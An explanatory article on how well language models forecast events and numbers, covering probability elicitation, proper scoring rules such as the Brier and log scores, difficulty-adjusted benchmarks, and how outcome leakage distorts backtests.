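# Can language models forecast reliably? What the studies show, and what follows for business and healthcare

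## What it means for a language model to make a prediction

Forecasting with language models means asking a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, how likely a future event is. People now ask models about elections, interest-rate decisions, late deliveries and deaths in hospital. The answer is usually a probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts only predictions that someone can score once the outcome is known. This includes "There is a 70% chance that the central bank cuts rates in March" but excludes even a well-informed essay on the outlook for rates, because no outcome could show how far off the essay was.

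### The model and its training cutoff

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next. They then train it further to follow instructions. Many recent models also write out long intermediate steps, called "reasoning", before the final answer.

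A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of the company's current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model. Some developers also publish a second date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. This date can be earlier than the training cutoff because people keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training data include little of what will eventually be written about the last weeks before the cutoff.

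A model lacks news from after its training cutoff unless it is given newer information. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with training data that ended in June, so at release it already lacked news from July and August. If an event happened before the cutoff, a correct "prediction" of it may be only recall.

### How a model states a probability

Researchers usually get a prediction from a language model by asking for one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) prints one such prompt in full. It instructs the model to write only "Probability:" followed by a number between 0.0 and 1.0, which a short program then extracts from the reply. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), the model answered yes or no and rated the likelihood on a coarser scale from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When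 a model writes out its reasoning first, it gives the number at the end.

The model generates that number as text. It writes "95" as a 9 and then a 5, drawing each digit from a set of probabilities over the alternatives, as *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out. The written figure doesn't show how likely the model was to write an 8 instead of the 9. The same prompt may produce 85 on another run.

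The alternative is to ignore what the model writes and read the probabilities of its answer tokens directly. Suppose the prompt asks whether a statement is true. At the first position of the reply the model gives some probability to "True", some to "False" and the rest to other tokens. The score is then

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "True" and 0.06 to "False", the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06), or 90%. The same calculation works for "Yes" and "No" on a question about the future.

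Most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). In mid-2025, Microsoft listed token probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on its platform. Users of commercial models therefore often have only the probability that the model writes in its answer.

The two methods can also give different results. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined the internal activity of the open model Gemma 3 27B and found that its stated confidence drew on information beyond the token probabilities. A weakness of the token score is that it depends on whatever text comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to quiz and exam questions, and changed only the text in front of them.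 The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A reference to "the model's probability" is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain it.

### Four different tasks

"Prediction" can refer to at least four language model tasks, which differ in their input, their output and the baseline the model must outperform.

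#### Answering a forecast question

A forecast question is a precisely worded question about a future event, with a rule and a date for deciding the answer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a good example. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. "Will it succeed?" is too vague to score, so the blogger asked how likely the rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040. An AI forecasting product from the company FutureSearch answered 7%.

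An event like this happens once, so forecasters have no record of earlier attempts to learn from. They often begin instead with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in the relevant group or period. Choosing the kind takes judgment. For the colds question, the base rate might be how often any common illness has halved within fourteen years, or how often medical projects with a similar budget have met their goals. These two rates could give quite different starting points.

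The natural comparisons for a language model's forecasts are forecasts by people and markets. A superforecaster is a person selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which competed in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. On Polymarket or Kalshi, a "Yes" contract pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance (Levy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*). A trader who believes the true chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, and buying it pushes the price up.

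#### Continuing a series of numbers

A shop has two years of daily sales figures and wants to forecast the next fourteen days. To use a language model directly, it would turn the figures into text. A prompt in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) does this by listing pairs of timestamp and value, and the model has to continue the list. The model returns a value for each of the fourteen days, preferably with a range around it. Its forecast has to beat those of statistical methods that extend trends and seasonal patterns. Xu and colleagues describe these methods, some of them decades old, as still strong and cheap to run.

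#### Predicting the outcome for one row of a table

A hospital may want to estimate the chance that a patient discharged today will be readmitted within thirty days. It keeps a table with one row per discharged patient and columns for age, diagnosis, blood results and earlier admissions. A telephone company may want a similar estimate of whether a customer will cancel. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) shows how to give a row from such a table to a language model. Its software uses the codebook of a US Census survey to turn one person's answers into ordinary sentences, adds a question about that person and reads a risk score from the answer tokens. Unlike the question about colds, this task often comes with thousands of past rows with known outcomes. A standard statistical method such as gradient-boosted trees, which combines many small decision rules, can learn from them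 directly.

#### Writing the code of a statistical model

Here the language model writes a program that learns from the data and makes the predictions, so the model need not state a probability itself. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) tested ten open models on four competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Each model had 4, 10 or 20 minutes to produce working code and a file of predictions, which Pinchuk scored against answers the model could not see. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) gives the language model the narrower role of proposing new components for an existing table-prediction model, and an ordinary search procedure tries out the combinations.

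### Why success at one task does not establish success at another

The tasks require different abilities. To answer a forecast question well, a model has to find and weigh news. Predicting an outcome from a row of patient data depends more on arithmetic than on reading, because the model has to give each of thirty columns the weight that past cases support. If the model writes code to make the prediction, other software does that arithmetic.

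*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this gap. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, small tables as plain text and asked it to classify new rows in a single pass, with no tools and no code. The model can write correct database queries, but it scored well below decades-old classifiers. It could read the tables, since it nearly always found and copied the answer when one column contained it, even among as many as 60 others. The study did not test how well the model would classify the rows by writing a program, and its main results rest on a single model.

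*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions about series of numbers. The models either read the raw values or wrote Python code to analyse the same data. On one benchmark, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 65.3% by reading to 70.4% with code, while qwen3-next-80b's fell from 63.5% to 56.4%. A model's accuracy with one method is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy with the other. The questions covered features such as noise and anomalies rather than future values, so the results bear on forecasting only indirectly.

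Researchers also use different benchmarks for the two, usually comparing event forecasts with those of people and markets, and numerical forecasts with those of statistical models. A high rank in a forecasting tournament on world politics is therefore weak evidence for using the same model to flag patients likely to be readmitted, where nobody has shown that it beats a regression.

### Bare models, forecasting systems and fine-tuning

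A forecast also depends on what surrounds the model. A forecasting system, also called a "bot", "scaffold" or "harness", is a language model together with its search tools, prompts and rules for combining answers. Two minutes into the colds question, one such system, FutureSearch, had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are further runs of a model that each research part of the question. After five minutes it had its 7% forecast, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A competing system said 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could share a mistake, and the outcome will not be known until 2040.

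Search gives a language model information from after its training cutoff. In a test on past events, it also risks temporal leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model. A good score applies to the whole system, so the same model may not do as well in a plain chat window.

Zero-shot use means using a model on a task without any training examples from that task, as when someone types a patient's details into a chatbot and asks for the risk of readmission. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Levy fine-tuned small versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 on 512 Polymarket questions, and rewarded probabilities close to the market price. Rewards based on the final outcome are noisy, because a single outcome can favor a bad forecast. The right forecast for a six on a fair die is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, an outcome-based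 reward is higher for a forecast of 100%. Fine-tuning is not always available; OpenAI, for example, does not support it for GPT-6 Astra.

### What "reliably" means

To call a forecaster reliable is to say that it passes five tests on the task in question.

A language model's forecasts should be accurate, meaning that their probabilities lie close to what happens. Proper scoring rules measure this by taking the probabilities themselves into account. The percentage of correct answers alone does not, because it depends on how hard the questions were. For example, Astral Codex Ten notes that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive.

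A language model's forecasts should be calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is separate from the ability to distinguish between cases. Suppose that 8% of a ward's patients return within a month, and a forecaster gives each of them an 8% chance of returning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help staff decide which patients to telephone.

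A model's prediction should stay the same when a question is reworded. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes two differently phrased versions of a question about whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports by 2035, which should get the same probability. Another pair asks whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 and whether half or less will be, and those two probabilities must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) extends the idea to combinations of events. For example, the probabilities of A and of B must have the same sum as the probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B". Anyone can run these checks before the outcome is known. But passing them doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate, since one that answers 50% to every question would pass them all. A model can also be accurate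 on one wording of a question and give a different answer to another, so *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends testing models on several paraphrases of each question.

A language model's forecast should be better than a cheap alternative, such as the base rate, the current market price, last year's figure for the same week or a simple regression, depending on the task. A forecast that only matches the alternative isn't worth the extra money and time.

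Finally, a model's predictions should be reliable on new cases. Garnelo and Czarnecki showed why this needs testing by removing every row of one category from the examples in the prompt, then asking the model to classify those rows. A method that learned only from the prompt could not name the missing category, and the ordinary classifiers all scored zero. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two well-known datasets, one of iris flowers and one of breast tumours, because it had seen them in training. A hospital's patients next year will not be in anyone's training data, and they may differ from last year's patients in ways that no earlier test could detect.

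## How a probability forecast is scored

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast probability and an outcome into a number. Some formulas that look sensible reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so that a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page on a website that collects and scores forecasts, applies this rule to the roll of a fair die. A forecaster who states the true one-in-six chance of rolling a six scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards understating the chance.

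A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The percentage of correct answers is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes an event is 51% likely can report 99% and expect the same score. The two strictly proper rules in common use are the Brier score and the log score.

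### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score of one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 if the forecaster was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

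Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. If she reports 80%, her Brier score will be 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.16. The table gives the same calculation for other reported probabilities.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.170 | −0.526 |
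| 80% | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.170 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.196 | −0.929 |

Honesty wins under both rules, and this holds for any belief. If the true chance is q, the expected Brier score is p² − 2pq + q, as Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, sets out. This can be rewritten as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. An error of 10 percentage points therefore adds just 0.01 to the score on average. The expected log score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which peaks when p equals q.

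The remaining part, q(1 − q), comes from chance in the event, so even a perfect forecaster rarely scores 0. When Hoessly simulated patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, forecasts that matched every risk exactly had a median Brier score of 0.167. A score of exactly 0 on real data is more likely to come from a mistake in the test than from a perfect model.

The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log score is −4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score barely rises, to 0.998, but the log score falls to −6.9. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants to reward good forecasts of consequential events with chances below 10% or above 90%.

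Hoessly discusses an example in which the Brier score and the log score rank two models differently. An event has a true chance of 10%, and one model forecasts 0% while the other forecasts 25%. The 0% model has the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125, but its expected log score is minus infinity because it gave no chance to an event that can happen. If the event is a death or a bankruptcy, most users would prefer the log score's ranking.

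One bad forecast can dominate an average log score, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The log score is also sensitive to errors in the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% for a search-based system that decided the answers to automatically written questions. With errors like these, a forecaster can improve its log score by moving its most extreme probabilities towards the middle, even if those are its actual estimates.

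### What a Brier score is made of

A single Brier score mixes several things. A standard formula, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, separates them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

In an invented example, a model gave 40 deliveries a 10% chance of being late and another 10 an 80% chance. Of the 50 deliveries, 10 arrived late.

| Forecast | Deliveries | Late | Observed frequency |
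|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Here 20% of deliveries were late, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. The 10% forecasts have no gap and the 80% forecasts have a gap of 0.2, which gives (40 × 0 + 10 × 0.04) / 50 = 0.008.

Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies lie from the base rate. Here it is (40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.4²) / 50 = 0.040. The formula subtracts resolution because forecasts that separate risky deliveries from safe ones should get a lower, and therefore better, score.

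The Brier score is therefore 0.008 − 0.040 + 0.160 = 0.128, the same as the average of the 50 individual scores. If the model had forecast 60% instead of 80%, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score would have been 0.120. That correction only requires changing the stated probabilities. To raise resolution, the model would have to sort the deliveries better, which usually requires better information.

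The split is exact only when every forecast in a group is the same. When there are many different probabilities, researchers sort them into ranges called bins, and the results depend somewhat on where the bins begin and end. Chance also affects the results more in small groups. If each of the ten deliveries really had an 80% chance of being late, six or fewer would be late about one time in eight.

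A low Brier score does not by itself establish good calibration. In one of Hoessly's simulations, one set of forecasts was always 10 percentage points too high, while another was 10 points too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176. The average forecast exceeded the average outcome by 9.5 percentage points in the first set and matched it in the second. Only the one-sided errors would badly mislead a hospital that adds up its patients' risks to plan beds.

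### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It is the average absolute gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. In the delivery example, ECE is (40 × 0 + 10 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.04.

Errors inside a bin can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 65% chance and nine of them happen, then gives ten others a 75% chance and only five happen. In a bin from 60% to 80%, the average forecast is 70%, and 14 of the 20 events, or 70%, happened. The ECE is zero, even though the forecaster gave the lower probability to the events that happened more often.

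AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to rank cases. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The delivery model scores 0.75.

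AUROC uses only the order of the forecasts, so it ignores whether the probabilities are right. A forecaster could give all ten late deliveries a 99% chance of being late and all forty punctual ones a 90% chance. The ranking would be perfect, but 90% is far too high for deliveries that all arrived on time. Another forecaster who gives every delivery a 20% chance is calibrated, since ten of the fifty were late, but those forecasts are as unhelpful as giving every patient on a ward the same 8%.

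| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery model (10% or 80%) | 0.128 | 0.040 | 0.75 |
| Perfect ranking (90% or 99%) | 0.648 | 0.722 | 1.00 |
| Always the base rate (20%) | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.50 |

The absurd probabilities are easier to fix than the identical ones. Recalibration, which adjusts probabilities with a formula fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, could change 90% to nearly 0 and keep 99% close to 100%, but it can't rank fifty forecasts that all give the same probability.

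The less useful forecaster can get the better ECE. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* uses the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a question about each one's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who says 1% for everybody has an ECE of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her ECE is worse, at about 0.01, because one in five of the front-runners won and none of the others did. But her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099, and so is her AUROC, at 0.98 against 0.5.

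### Reference forecasts and skill

The conclave's Brier scores look superb only because almost every answer was "no". To judge a raw score, one needs the score of a reference forecast on the same questions. The skill score makes the comparison:

skill = 1 − BS / BS_ref,

where BS is the forecaster's Brier score and BS_ref is the reference's. A skill of 1 is perfection, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative number means worse.

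The usual reference is the base rate. If 20% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.16, so a raw score of 0.15 has a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.16, or only about 6%. If half the events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the same raw score of 0.15 has a skill of 40%. A 20% base rate is realistic for forecasting tournaments. Metaculus reported that 80% of the yes-or-no questions in its mid-2025 bot tournament resolved "No".

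The delivery model's skill is 1 − 0.128/0.16, or 20%. The forecaster with the perfect ranking has a skill of about −300%, so anyone who needed probabilities would have done far better with the base rate.

Comparing raw Brier scores across datasets can make worse forecasts look better. Hoessly simulated forecasts of osteoporosis, which 7% of people in the underlying survey data had, and of smoking, at 26%. Osteoporosis forecasts that were 10 percentage points too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.168 for smoking forecasts that matched the true probabilities. Compared with always forecasting the base rate, however, the osteoporosis forecasts improved the score by only about 2%, while the smoking forecasts improved it by about 13%.

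That 13% is also the most anyone could achieve on the smoking data, though the skill score alone doesn't show this. If all the true risks are close to the average, even a perfect forecaster will barely beat the base rate, so a low score may mean that the events are hard to tell apart.

It also helps to check which reference forecast a study used. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger translate Brier scores of 0.101 and 0.081 into 60% and 68% of the possible improvement over always saying 50%. Those percentages would be lower if the reference were always forecasting the base rate, unless half the events happened, and lower still if it were a good market price.

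Averaging scores over different kinds of questions has a related weakness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score, although an insurer might well pay more for the first.

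### Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions

Skill scores work best when everyone answers the same questions. But models are released and retired over time, people answer a few hundred questions at most, and, as *An IRT forecasting model* points out, a forecaster's average depends on which events it happened to forecast. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compared seven models, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and differences between models for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, but the choice of questions clearly mattered much more.

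A simple remedy is to take a system's Brier score on each question and subtract the average score of all systems on that question, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does. A negative result means that the system did better than average on the questions it answered, though the average still depends on how good the other systems were.

The best-known adjustment comes from ForecastBench. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, introduced this benchmark, which puts new questions about the future to language models every two weeks and has also collected forecasts from people. Its difficulty-adjusted Brier score for a question is

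raw Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, difficulty is the squared error of the market or crowd forecast. Questions generated from datasets, such as whether a price will rise, have no market, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty. The model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and estimates both from all the forecasts together.

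Suppose forecaster A scores 0.03 on questions where the market scored 0.02, and forecaster B scores 0.18 on questions where the market scored 0.20. On raw scores, A looks six times better. If the average difficulty is 0.11, their adjusted scores are 0.12 and 0.09, so B did better. A forecaster that copied the market's price on the day the forecasts were due would score exactly 0.11, because the benchmark uses that price to measure difficulty.

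*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that recomputed the benchmark's scores, reports that the benchmark's operators tested several scoring methods on simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew. The adjusted score tracked true skill more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

However, an adjusted score may not show how few questions two forecasters have both answered. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters shared no questions, so the comparison relied entirely on other models. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that such a comparison is "extrapolated, not head-to-head". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is correct.

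The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that it is not. When the market's squared error rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. A set with many questions that were hard for the market therefore makes most forecasters look better than they are. Correcting for this changed the score by only 0.0006 on the superforecasters' questions.

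### The Brier Index

Squared probabilities are hard to interpret. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a rescaled version, the Brier Index:

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

The index converts Brier scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Perfect forecasts score 100, always saying 50% scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0. A Brier score of 0.101 becomes 68.2, and one of 0.081 becomes 71.5. A forecaster would score 71.5 by giving a probability of 71.5% to every event that happened and 28.5% to every event that did not.

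The index is different from the percentage of correct answers, though the two are easily confused. A forecaster who gives a 51% chance to every event that happens and a 49% chance to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of only 51.

The square root also makes a given drop in Brier score add more to the index when the score is already low. Cutting the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23 adds 2.0 points, while cutting it from 0.10 to 0.08 adds 3.3. A steady fall in the Brier score therefore looks like accelerating progress on the index, which matters to anyone extrapolating a trend.

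Whether Brier scores are averaged before or after taking the square root can also change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.16 on two types of question, and another has 0.07 on both. Averaging their indices puts the first ahead, 75 to 73.5, although its average Brier score is worse, 0.085 against 0.07. ForecastBench avoids this by averaging the Brier scores first.

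Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper but withdrew that claim in March 2026. With a single question, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would maximise the expected index by saying 100%. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added, and in their example it almost disappeared with ten independent questions.

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has ranked forecasters by an index computed from the difficulty-adjusted score, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since July 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty that the formula adds back, which rose by 36.9% as harder questions entered the pool. Index values from different dates are therefore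 not comparable.

### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus accounts for question difficulty by comparing forecasters on the same question. Its peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on that question, so the peer scores on any question add up to zero. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40%, and the event happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92, and their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55.

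The ordinary peer score averages over the time a question is open, which rewards early forecasts and prompt updates. A "spot" peer score uses only the forecasts in place at one moment. A head-to-head score is a spot peer score between two forecasters. It equals 100 × ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second forecasters gave to the actual outcome. If the first said an event was 80% likely and the second said 60%, the first gains 29 points if the event happens and loses 69 if it does not.

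A peer score measures accuracy only relative to the other entrants. The same forecasts can earn +20 against weak opponents and −5 against strong ones, so scores from tournaments with different entrants are hard to compare. For its leaderboard of models, Metaculus combines many head-to-head comparisons into a number it calls a "skill score", with GPT-4o fixed at 0. This differs from the skill score 1 − BS/BS_ref.

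An average score can also hide how often each side forecast better. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' average head-to-head score was close to parity, at −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). But the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, and many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Someone who needs one forecast could reasonably interpret this result differently from someone who needs a thousand.

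Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, because a bot can reach a high average by getting lucky on a few questions. In one Metaculus tournament, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Ranking by the sum therefore also rewards bots for answering more questions.

Even a proper score stops rewarding honest forecasts when only first place counts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of questions about 2025 written before the US presidential election of November 2024. An honest forecaster would account for both possible winners in every answer. A forecaster that treated one result as certain would score badly if wrong, but if right it would beat every honest rival on dozens of related questions at once. When many systems compete on such a set, the top score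 probably overstates the ability of the system that earned it, and only a test on events from another period can show by how much.

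## How to test a forecaster without giving away the answer

A good score means little if the forecaster could have known the outcome. Researchers test language models in two ways. In a live test, the model forecasts events that have not happened yet, and the researchers wait for the outcomes. In a backtest, the model forecasts past events as if from a date before they happened.

A live test cannot leak outcomes, because they have not happened yet. But it is slow, and FutureSearch says the wait leads teams to release versions that only looked good during development. Nobody can repeat a live test exactly, since new information keeps appearing on the web. Results also vary from round to round. One system ranked fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks of FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week.

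A backtest gives results almost at once because it uses past questions whose outcomes are already known. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 1,417 such questions, enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. The systems needed five or six minutes per question. The danger is temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date can reach the model through its training data, its search results or the questions themselves.

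### Outcomes in the training data

A model may recall events from before its training cutoff instead of forecasting them, so researchers prefer questions that resolved after that date. However, developers publish cutoff dates to warn users about outdated answers. A date good enough for that purpose may be too early for a test, because the model may have learned about some later events in training.

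*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a possible example of a model containing information from after its documented cutoff. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a documented cutoff of October 2023, and it told a user that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When an instruction gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. This isn't conclusive, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit and the date may have been a guess.

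Some developers don't publish their models' cutoffs. FutureSearch estimated the dates for three such models by asking about events from different months and noting the last month for which each model answered correctly. Asking the models for their cutoffs didn't work, because two gave dates months away from the estimates and the third never gave one.

The release date is a safer limit, since a model cannot learn anything new once its weights stop changing. But the instructions given to the model can still contain later news. In 2025, the standing instructions in Anthropic's chat service reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration that January, although the model's training data ended in November 2024.

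### Search results from after the forecast date

Most forecasting systems search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the forecast date. The obvious method is to use the search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They ran searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened, and used a language model to rate about a hundred pages per question for leaks.

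| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The leaks had several causes. A missile database first published in 2017 passed the filter, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. A box of related stories beside a 2016 article reported a launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal answers. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which nearly answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

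El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on scores using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page that revealed the answer. Gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages at all, and 0.108 with only pages that had strong or complete leaks. The effect in an ordinary backtest would probably be smaller, because fewer than half of all the questions in the study had such a page and a real search mixes leaky pages with clean ones.

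Correct dates would not fully solve the problem, because search engines would still use today's ranking to order old pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows a search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, in which the city's Institute of Virology appears prominently. The institute became world-famous only with COVID-19, so these results would have given a forecaster in 2018 a hint about the pandemic.

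### Questions chosen or worded with hindsight

A question can give away its answer even if the model has no memory of the event and no access to the web. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer immediately. The answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040.

A backtest can also give away answers if it includes only questions that have already resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* uses the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the question could have resolved by then only if she had died. At least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024 had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those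 that Tao and colleagues used in 2025 were trivial for the same reason. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the test date.

Questions written after the event can also give away their answers, because researchers often generate them from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* estimates that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are this specific, though it calls the judgment subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting such clues.

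Events can be missing from the test for similar reasons. If a company closes in early 2025, newspapers soon stop writing about it, so a program that generates questions from the news is unlikely to include one about the company's revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could well have faced that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot detect leakage

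*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that the usual check for memorised outcomes is uninformative. The check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. Better scores on the earlier questions are supposed to indicate leakage.

A model's scores would tend to fall as the events it forecasts get further past its training cutoff, even if it had memorised nothing. Its training data legitimately contains more information about the period around the cutoff, just as someone who read the newspapers until last week can forecast next week better than next year.

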